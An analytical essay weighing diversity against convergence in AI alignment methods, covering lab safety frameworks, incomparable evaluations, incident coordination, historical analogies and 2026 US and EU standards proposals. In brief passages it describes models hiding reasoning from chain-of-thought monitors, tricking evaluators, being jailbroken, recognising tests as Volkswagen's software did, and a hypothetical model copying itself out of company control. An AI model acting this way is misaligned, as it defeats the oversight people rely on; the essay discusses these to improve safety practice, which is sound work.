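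The analogies are weaker for irreversible mistakes. Security engineers assume that somebody will eventually break in, and they plan to recover. Reis and La Cava want AI developers to do the same, which helps only if recovery is possible. They also accept that running many methods takes more computing power and produces more false alarms. But their central advice is sound, and OpenAI already follows a version of it. Pachocki explains that the company tries not to train on its models' chains of thought, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. None of this requires rival schools of research, and Reis and La Cava want the field to become more unified, with shared terms, conferences and databases.

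### AE Studio's program and survey

In 2023, AE Studio, a software consultancy that had worked on brain-computer interfaces, announced that it would look for "neglected approaches" to alignment. It listed ten, including studying how the brain produces empathy, using brain-computer interfaces to map human values, developing provably safe architectures, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

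AE Studio supported this with a simple model. If each neglected approach *i* independently has probability *pᵢ* of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*). With 100 approaches at 1% each, that is about 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, and at 0.1% each the chance falls to about 10%. The model also leaves out the resources needed to pursue 100 approaches and how anyone would recognize the crucial one.

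*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results of AE Studio's April 2024 survey of alignment researchers. About 125 people responded, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. AE Studio had promised AI safety organizations $40 for each eligible response and donated about $3,720, which suggests that only around 93 responses were eligible. About 18% of respondents led or helped lead an alignment organization, and roughly 40% had been involved in the field for at least two years.

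On a five-point agreement scale, respondents generally disagreed both that alignment research was on track to solve alignment and that current research covered the space of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues conclude that the field should pursue more neglected approaches.

The answer about coverage supports this. The answer about being on track supports it less, because a pessimist could instead want more work on the existing approaches, or more time, and about two-thirds of respondents favored pausing or slowing AI development. Respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theoretical work, the category in which AE Studio places its own neglected approaches. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. That may be true, but the ranking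 is equally consistent with researchers having looked at the alternatives and found them unpromising. The survey is from 2024 and its respondents chose to take part, so it is modest evidence of what the field thinks and weaker evidence of what would work.

### Weak ideas, and ideas that nobody adopts

Critics object that seeking diversity for its own sake leads funders to support weak ideas. Supporters reply that the most valuable projects often have a low chance of success, and that funders can limit the cost by starting with small grants and reviewing them after 6 to 12 months. They add that AI safety has much more money than before, so failing to fund a good but strange idea is now a bigger risk than wasting a grant.

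This is a fair defense of long shots, but an unusual idea is useful as insurance only if it might work where the main approach fails. One of AE Studio's ten ideas was to train models on signals from people's brains instead of their stated preferences. When a reader raised concerns, AE Studio accepted that a model could use these signals to get better at tricking its human evaluators, and noted that existing methods already have this problem to a lesser extent. The idea is unfamiliar, but it shares a central weakness of RLHF. Funders should ask how a proposal would fail before they count it as diversification, and by that test the critics are right about some of the neglected ideas.

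The other objection is that an approach gives no protection if no laboratory adopts it. Adoption depends largely on the *safety tax*, the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer. AE Studio itself raised this objection in response to a proposed model design, arguing that safety methods specific to an uncompetitive design probably wouldn't transfer to the models that pose the danger. For this reason it built one of its own methods as an extra training objective that assumes little about the model's design. But it also argued that provably safe architectures deserve more funding because their safety tax may be high and research could reduce it.

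These replies are compatible, but they justify different levels of funding. A method that a laboratory can add to its existing models needs only modest evidence to be worth funding. Scientist AI partly fits this description, because a developer could use it to supervise a conventional agent. An approach that would replace the whole training process also needs a believable account of who would adopt it and why. Regulation could prompt a switch, and Pachocki wants governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards. A frightening accident could also prompt one, but anyone who argues for diversity because mistakes may be irreversible can't assume that the first serious accident will leave time to switch.

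## The case for converging, and what fragmented practice costs

Someone who shares all these doubts about current methods can still want the field to converge. Experts and computing power are scarce, and one decent method that everybody uses and improves may prevent more harm than ten promising ones that nobody finishes. Working on alternatives takes up those resources now, but helps only if the main approach fails and a neglected one succeeds. Well-informed people also chose the methods that laboratories now share, which is some reason to think those methods are good.

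### Agreement as evidence

If several capable people start from different places and arrive at the same research problem, the problem is probably important. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this argument about his own work in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP. By then he, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Paul Christiano were all trying to work out what abstractions are and where human concepts come from. Wentworth had reached the question through biology and economics, and he called the result "convergent evolution". Later that year, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he described such agreement as a standard sign that a field is about to form a shared framework.

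Such agreement is stronger evidence when the researchers reached it independently. Suppose that an agenda has a 10% chance of being the right one, and that a good researcher has a 40% chance of settling on it if it is right and a 10% chance if it is not. If three researchers settle on it independently, the chance that it is right rises to about 88%, but if two of them just followed the first, it rises to only about 31%.

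Wentworth, Garrabrant and Christiano fell between the two cases, probably closer to the second. Wentworth told AXRP that he had known the ideas of MIRI's circle since college, had followed MIRI's work for years and had attended its summer program in 2019. When a reader of *The Plan 2022 Update* asked which of Garrabrant's work addressed the same problem, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on it, but that the two occasionally discussed it in person.

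Wentworth responds that plenty of people, including many of MIRI's own employees, had the same exposure to MIRI and did not end up with similar views. This shows that exposure alone doesn't produce agreement. But the people who followed MIRI and reached different views are also evidence, and an argument that starts from the three who agreed leaves them out. The three also agreed only on a question, and people who share a question can still propose very different safety architectures.

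Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By December 2024 he had given up that hope. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argued that the field had instead gathered around easy problems, and explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Bob works on debate and soon has small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. After some years, most people in the field are like Bob, whether or not his problem was the important one.

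Something similar could happen among companies. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers, one who believes alignment is incompatible with racing to build advanced AI and one whose views allow some racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy. If several companies choose this way, their agreement is mostly evidence of which views companies find acceptable.

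Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones. A critical reviewer of his essay went further, arguing that much of what he complains about is sensible prioritization, because researchers should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was mainly objecting to other people's taste in research. Both think researchers gather where progress is possible, but they disagree about whether that is a good guide to what matters.

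Lack of interest in a research direction is also evidence against it. If somebody has promoted a direction for many years and convinced nobody, the most likely explanation is that it is not very productive. But in a field where newcomers need quick results to get their next grant, a good but slow idea could easily fail to attract interest too.

### Pooling people and computing power

Some research questions take a minimum number of people to answer. Suppose it takes 20 researchers three years to find out whether a method works on large models. If 60 researchers split evenly over 12 methods, each method gets five people, and after three years nobody knows whether any of the 12 works. If they split over three methods instead, they would know whether each of the three works. Spreading computing power thinly makes this worse, because 12 teams with small models could get discouraging results even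 for methods that would work on large ones.

This is a good argument against spreading people very thinly, especially if time is short, but a weaker one for moving everybody to the largest approach. Ten more people would probably add little to the hundreds working on iterative alignment, whereas they could at least double the number working on Scientist AI. This supports having fewer, larger alternatives, which someone who wants to keep several approaches alive could also accept.

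A shared method also lets results accumulate. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how a field works before its researchers share a paradigm, a framework based on achievements they accept. Each school has to rebuild the subject from its foundations and spends much of its effort arguing with the others. Once researchers share a paradigm, they can take the foundations for granted and study narrow problems in great detail, which Kuhn called normal science. He thought this was also how scientists discover that a paradigm is wrong, because they notice an anomaly only when they know precisely what to expect.

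Alignment research has some of the problems that Kuhn associated with fields that lack a paradigm. Wentworth said in 2022 that researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask, and that he couldn't easily explain the skills the work required. He spent much of that year training newcomers, and estimated that his program saved participants at least three years of working through the same first few bad ideas. He was assessing his own program, but even if the real figure is one year, a field that grows by a fifth annually loses a lot of time this way.

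Kuhn's account is less helpful on when to converge. He was describing fields in which most researchers had accepted one achievement because it solved problems that its rivals could not. If laboratories adopt a method because it makes assistants more useful, they get some of the benefits of normal science without this evidence that the method is right. Researchers can also do years of careful normal science on a method and learn little about how it behaves in conditions that nobody has been able to test.

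A shortage of people becomes a weaker reason to pool effort if automated safety research works widely. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI systems acting as researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while trying to preserve the model's general abilities. The best of their methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. But the automated researchers needed public benchmarks to optimize against, so they are most useful for methods and problems that already have accepted measures. Automated research could therefore push the field further toward the approaches it already shares.

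Accumulated work can also have effects that safety researchers don't want. *What just happened?* contends that a shared paradigm of "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading companies push, in the name of safety, toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. RLHF is an obvious candidate for this worry because it made language models much better products. As more people improve a method that serves both safety and usefulness, both are likely to advance faster, and it is hard to tell which gains more.

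### Methods that companies will actually use

Because the safety tax affects adoption, a method with a low tax can reduce total risk more than a more effective method with a high tax. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 10%. If all five adopt a low-tax method that halves their risk, the chance falls to about 5%. If instead only one company adopts a high-tax method that removes 90% of its risk, the chance is still about 8%.

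These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone might support RLHF and related methods even if they thought a more expensive method, such as Scientist AI, was more reliable.

Convergence can also lower the tax. Once many developers use a method, they share the cost of tools and of learning how to apply it, and no company loses customers to a rival for using it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a company's protections are less effective if its competitors don't adopt comparable ones. If one company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack and another's doesn't, the attacker uses the second. Anthropic has allowed for this by noting that it can lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without that safeguard, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026).

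So the tax depends partly on what other laboratories do, and comparing methods by their current tax may be unfair to the alternatives. A high-tax method could become practical if every laboratory had to use it. But no company can make that happen alone, and it wouldn't be sensible to impose a method on the whole industry before knowing that it works. For a laboratory choosing a method this year, the low-tax methods have an advantage.

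### Safety policies with different thresholds

The leading companies' safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Every frontier company has agreed to have such a policy, under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that the thresholds differ in scope, specificity and the risks they cover.

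Two companies can use similar words for different things. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that company thresholds often don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. A model might be harmless in a beginner's hands but very useful to a professional hacker. One company could test it with beginners and another with professionals, and both could say they tested whether the model can automate attacks on well-defended targets.

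Most of the policies also measure risk against what existing AI systems make possible. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass even though the total increase may be large. A company that compared its model with what people could do without AI might reach the opposite conclusion from the same test results.

Companies also differ in who makes decisions about safety. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The policies increasingly share a broad structure, but Anthropic gives central responsibility to a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI to a Safety Advisory Group and Microsoft to its executive officers. The companies also consult outside experts at different points and to different degrees. Some of this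 variation is reasonable, because Anthropic mainly makes AI while Microsoft develops it alongside many other products, so the same chain of responsibility might not suit both.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, and it provides the best numbers on what companies lose by not learning from each other. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, about three times the median. The typical company could therefore have a much better policy by copying what others in the industry have already written.

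The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be much more than they do. The criteria also come from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. If the companies converged on the best of what they have now, a score of 54% would still fall well short of what those industries expect, and the companies might then find it harder to agree on the rest.

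Companies can also make the same commitments and still act differently. An assessment cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting the files that contain their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders can say little about whether companies follow their safety policies, partly because no standardized external audits exist.

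### Tests that nobody can compare

Evaluations have had the same problem for longer. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues noted in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (November 2024) that no standards existed for the quality of tests of general-purpose AI. Small changes in a question's wording or a test's structure could produce substantially different results. Even with the wording fixed, one science benchmark gave noisy scores over ten runs. If two laboratories report different scores on a dangerous ability, the difference may come only from the tests and not from the models.

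The threat a developer has in mind also affects what a good test result means. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not what would happen after someone removed its safeguards through further training, which is cheap to do with a model that anyone can download. The result may have been accurate for the model as shipped, but it was a poor guide to the risk of releasing a model that others could modify.

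Different formats also lead to duplicated work. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer, the EU's AI Office and independent experts acting for that office may each evaluate the same model. If their software is incompatible, each has to rebuild the others' tests to run them. Paskov and colleagues wanted tests that an evaluator could plug into any model with little engineering, and mentioned early tools of this kind from METR and the UK AI Safety Institute. They expected such tests to save money for governments and outside evaluators, and to reduce the advantage that expensive compliance gives to large companies. But they didn't estimate the savings, so duplicated testing plausibly costs money, but the amount is unmeasured.

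OpenAI and Anthropic encountered many of these difficulties in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards in order to test the models themselves.

The exercise produced useful findings about both companies' models. OpenAI found that Claude was very good at respecting the priority of instructions but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models in Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely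 to help with misuse.

OpenAI warned that these were not exact comparisons, and its details show how much can go wrong:

- The two companies structure their system and developer messages differently, so OpenAI left out the tests that used developer messages.
- One set of tests replayed conversations in which people had managed to break OpenAI's own models. Claude did well on them, as OpenAI expected, but it might have had other weaknesses that the conversations didn't touch.
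- In one jailbreak test, Claude was about level with o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.

OpenAI still found the tests fairly straightforward to run, and thought more standardization would make the next round easier. Two willing companies could mostly overcome the fragmentation, but it was a bigger problem for anyone who wanted to use the published numbers to decide which model was safer.

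The exchange was also valuable partly because the companies' tests differed. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing, bizarre behavior, and spirituality and gratitude because they went beyond the areas it prioritized itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. If both companies had used one standard set of tests, the exchange would have been easier, but they would have learned less from it.

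The exercise also did not quickly become routine. More than a year later, in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were close to an agreement to repeat it. That same month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a joint standards body.

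### No joint plan for an emergency

Mismatched tests mostly waste effort and confuse outsiders. The lack of a joint plan could do more damage, because it matters most when something has already gone wrong. Mengesha argues that company safety policies focus on prevention and barely address how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. These groups have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross domains and no agreed way to escalate a warning, and they don't know what the others would do after detecting a problem internally.

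One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody has been badly hurt, and it isn't clear how dangerous the model is. The company has to decide whom to tell, cloud providers have to decide whether to search for the copy, and other laboratories need to know whether their own models could do the same. Under current policies, these organizations might be discussing most of these questions for the first time.

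Other fields have prepared for such conversations. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so that people in different countries don't have to negotiate what a word means during an accident. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time. Under these arrangements, countries can still build different kinds of reactors and run their hospitals differently.

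Uncertainty about other people's plans can also reduce prevention. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that happens if the total falls below a threshold. When players didn't know the exact threshold, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome. Mengesha attributes this to each player expecting less from the others and so giving less. AI companies have money, lawyers and repeated dealings with each other, so they may do better than players in a laboratory, but they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are.

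The proposed remedy is a registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, and companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans saying "if this happens, we will do that". The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and regular exercises would test them. Mengesha admits that organizations might file impressive plans they can't or don't intend to carry out. The case for the registry also rests on analogy, with no estimate of how much faster or better a coordinated response would be. Still, asking five companies whom they would call seems like little effort compared with the harm that could result from not knowing.

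### The Baltimore fire

The classic example of incompatible equipment in an emergency is the Baltimore fire that began on February 7, 1904, burned for about 30 hours and destroyed more than 1,500 buildings. Fire engines arrived by train from Washington the same day, and others followed from Philadelphia, New York and elsewhere. Many visiting crews couldn't connect their hoses to Baltimore's hydrants because the couplings had different diameters or screw threads. Some wrapped canvas around the joints and got a weak, leaking supply of water.

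Mismatched hose couplings meant that crews who had traveled for hours with working engines could do much less than they should have. Matching couplings might not have saved the city center, since the wind was strong and the fire had spread widely before most of these crews arrived. Investigators later found more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling in use across the United States.

The National Fire Protection Association adopted a national standard for the diameter and thread of hose couplings in 1905, but cities were much slower to use it. A century after the fire, Seck and Evans (2004) surveyed large American cities for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that only 18 of 48 had hydrants that met the standard. In the 1991 firestorm in Oakland, California, visiting crews again needed adapters, because Oakland's hydrants had three-inch outlets and the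 standard was two and a half inches.

Cities had understandable reasons to wait. Each city's hoses already fitted its own hydrants, and switching meant replacing or reworking thousands of hydrants and all its hoses at once. A shared standard would have helped only in the rare fire too large for the local brigade. Adapters were a cheap partial solution, if crews brought enough of them. An AI company that has built its internal tests and alarms around its own definitions is in a similar position, although software is easier to change than hydrants.

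The hose couplings are an argument for agreeing on the places where organizations have to connect. Crews from Washington and New York could have used different engines, ladders and tactics from Baltimore's and still have been useful if their hoses had fitted, and the different tactics might even have helped.

### American and French nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a better test of whether to converge on a whole design. American utilities ordered reactors from four main manufacturers and hired many different engineering firms to build the plants around them, so that even reactors of the same basic model differed from site to site. In France, the state-owned utility EDF ordered its main fleet from one manufacturer, Framatome, in a few standard series. It ended up with 58 pressurized-water reactors: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300, and four of about 1,450. (Almost all the reactors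 in both countries were light-water reactors, a type whose early dominance raises separate questions.)

Grubler (2010) estimated that the real cost per unit of capacity in France more than tripled between the first reactors and the last, which he called "negative learning by doing". If standardization makes construction cheaper, costs should have fallen as EDF gained experience. EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so he reconstructed the costs from public records of its yearly investment. Costs still rose much less in France than in the United States.

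Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) returned to the question with better data, the construction costs from EDF's accounts that the French national audit office had published in 2012. In these data, the most expensive reactors cost roughly twice as much as the cheapest, and the paper concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase in costs. They found that the move to larger reactors had raised costs, but that within a series of the same type, costs fell and safety performance improved with experience.

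Both studies show that French costs rose, but their estimates of the increase differ. The later study has stronger data because it uses recorded costs, whereas Grubler had to infer them. It also explains how a standardized program could become more expensive. Each time EDF moved to a new, larger design, it lost some of what its builders had learned on the old one. In a study of France and the United States, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) found that experience lowered construction costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again.

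Standardization probably explains part of France's advantage over the United States, but nobody can tell exactly how much, because the countries also differed in other ways. The United States tightened its safety rules while many plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and high interest rates made delays very expensive. France had one customer, one manufacturer and stable regulation as well as standard designs.

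The disadvantage became obvious much later. In late 2021, inspectors at EDF's Civaux plant found stress corrosion cracks near welds in the emergency cooling pipes. Because the reactors were so similar, EDF had to assume that others had the same problem. It shut down all four reactors of the newest series and then found cracks in some of the 1,300-megawatt reactors too. By late August 2022, 32 of its 56 reactors were offline, about a dozen of them because of corrosion or checks for it. Most of the others were down for maintenance, some of which the pandemic had delayed. EDF's nuclear output in France fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in over 40 years, during a European energy crisis.

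The damage varied by reactor design. The most vulnerable reactors were the newest series and the later version of the 1,300-megawatt series, and the French nuclear regulator said the layout of their pipes was a likely cause. The 900-megawatt reactors had a different layout, closer to the original American design, and were much less affected. If EDF had built all 58 reactors to its latest design, it might have had to shut down nearly all of them. EDF had learned somewhat less because its designs varied, but that limited variety also kept more than half of its reactors out of the most vulnerable group.

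Standardization also made the recovery easier. Once EDF knew which pipes to examine, it could develop one inspection technique and one repair, and use them at many plants. An AI company that finds a flaw in a shared training method could publish a fix that works for every company using it. But EDF found the cracks before they caused an accident, and it could shut down the reactors while it repaired them. If a similar flaw appeared in every leading AI model, the companies would have to choose between withdrawing products that a billion people use and leaving them running.

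### Costs of different methods, and costs of different tests

The leading AI laboratories already use broadly similar methods, yet their thresholds, test results and emergency plans don't match. Most of the documented fragmentation in AI therefore can't come from differing methods, and more convergence on method would do little to reduce it. For example, two companies that train their models identically could still disagree about whether a threshold refers to novices or experts.

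Companies with different safety architectures could still use the same scale for incidents, share a contact list and report how many times they ran each test. A few difficulties do come from the systems themselves, such as the message formats that led OpenAI to leave out some of its tests. These are more a matter of compatibility than of basic design, and an adapter would often be enough.

Using different methods also has drawbacks, mainly in research and engineering. Small teams may never grow large enough to learn anything, a fix for one kind of system may be useless for another, and builders lose experience whenever they change designs. The French reactors are good evidence that such losses are real, and that avoiding them depends on repeating nearly the same design. Two laboratories that both use RLHF but keep their data and rewards secret may learn little from each other, even if their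 methods look similar from outside. To benefit fully from convergence, they would have to share much more than they do now, which would also lead them to share more of each other's mistakes.

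## The case for common tests with a free choice of method

The fragmentation is mostly in tests and plans, while the worry about early convergence is mainly about methods, so a middle position is possible. Developers would share definitions, tests, incident report forms and rules about evidence, but each would choose its own safety methods. A company that relied on RLHF and one that relied on a Scientist AI would have to answer the same questions about cyberattacks and deception, and outsiders could compare their answers.

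Common tests with a free choice of method would avoid most of the problems caused by incomparable evaluations without putting the same flaw in every model. But this works only if the tests can be roughly neutral between methods, and there are reasons to doubt that they can.

### Method standards and outcome standards

A *method standard* prescribes how a developer achieves safety. It could, for example, require a model to write down its reasoning in text that people can read. An *outcome standard* prescribes what the developer must show and leaves the method open. It could require that beginners who use the model do no better at planning a biological attack than beginners who use only a search engine. A developer could meet this standard by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or screening requests with a separate classifier.

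Outcome standards suit anyone who is unsure which method is best, but they only work if the outcome can be measured. Some outcomes can be measured with an experiment that compares two groups of beginners, but rare failures are much harder to measure. If a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. No number of trials in a test environment can directly measure whether a model would take control if it had a real chance to, so every test for that danger is a proxy.

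The policy scholars Coglianese and Lazer described a third kind of rule in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under such a rule, a company must study its own risks, write a plan and follow it, as food processors must do for contamination. They argued that this kind of rule makes most sense when companies differ a lot and outcomes are hard to measure. An outcome standard is usually better when outcomes are easy to measure, and a regulator can more easily prescribe a method when companies are alike. The leading AI laboratories are fairly alike and their worst outcomes are hard to measure, so this argument gives some support to method standards. But it assumes that the regulator knows a method that works, and nobody knows one for AI safety.

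Companies can also satisfy the test for an outcome standard without achieving the outcome. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The emissions rule left carmakers free to choose their technology, but the test was predictable. AI models sometimes recognize tests too, and this can happen without an engineer deciding to cheat.

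### What the American proposals would fix

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American standards body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding. Benchmarks would determine which models count as "frontier", and developers would share those models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Submitting a model would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in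 the United States.

Nearly all of this concerns outcomes, but Hassabis also wants the tests to check for two "best practices": watermarks on AI-generated images and human-readable reasoning. The second is a standard for methods, and it would exclude a model that reasons only in its internal activity, even if its developer had found a better way to monitor it. It might still be worth having, because a company could otherwise gain an advantage over more careful rivals by giving up readable reasoning to make its model faster. But Lindsey and Pachocki both think reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, so laboratories could end up having to preserve a safeguard that is no longer very informative.

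In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

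The result is a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information reported in September that the companies intended to start it without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 writes that the Authority would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. These functions leave the choice of method open. The Authority would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which could easily turn into a list of approved methods. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which some members thought had too few resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that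 nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

The White House accord of September is further along but less specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce them.

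*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

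The one outcome the accord names is that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this wording from the White House. The published commitments include no common test for this outcome and do not define "unexpected". Most of the accord's other commitments are management-based regulation without a regulator. If "internal standards" means that each company writes its own, there could be six different minimum standards in February, all compliant with the accord.

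This leaves methods free, but it gives outsiders little to compare and auditors no shared criteria. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because those who do careful work could lose business to those who don't. The concern is reasonable, though an auditor gains from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Jha and colleagues have a similar worry about auditors under the European Union's AI Act. Auditors without common criteria may also treat whatever the best-known laboratory does as normal practice, which would mean converging on its method without anyone having chosen to.

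Congress has more demanding options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and independent organizations would do the testing. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet government-set standards. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which constrains how a company develops its models as well as what it must show. None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026.

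### The European code

The European Union has gone furthest in putting the middle position into a legal framework. Its AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as evaluating the models and reducing serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how to meet those duties. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

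Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, assesses four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. For example, a developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and ten if somebody has died. Shared reporting of this kind works equally well for any safety architecture.

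The chapter is fairly open about methods. Its examples of protections include current practices such as filtering training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse requests and screening its outputs. They also include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behavior, which is the aim of guaranteed-safe AI. The security measures are more specific, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. So the code is mostly a mixture of outcome standards and management-based rules.

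The Act's *harmonized standards*, technical standards that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request, could change this. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. It may still use another method, but then it has to persuade the regulator that it complies. Most companies would probably choose the legally safer option, so a voluntary standard that described one method in detail could have much the same effect as a requirement.

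Work on the standards has mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and it has been slow. The standards organizations missed their 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, largely because the standards weren't ready. For general-purpose models, the code serves in place of a harmonized standard until one exists. The Act lets the Commission enforce these developers' duties from August 2026. The delay in writing a standard probably helps developers of unusual systems, because a new method is likely to satisfy the code more easily than it would a detailed technical standard.

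### When to write a standard

The European delay illustrates a wider problem of timing that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. AI safety has this problem too, and its science of testing is also immature. A standard written now may measure the wrong thing, but one written in five years may have to accommodate whatever the laboratories have built by then.

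The middle position can partly avoid the dilemma because some of its parts require less knowledge than others. If an incident form has a bad category, its owners can revise the form, and the old reports are still useful. A poor shared test does a little more damage, even without a pass mark, because laboratories may work to improve their scores on it. A pass mark that decides whether a company can sell its model is the most dangerous part to get wrong. It makes sense to agree on definitions and incident reports first, then on tests, and to set pass marks only when there is evidence that passing predicts safe behavior in real use.

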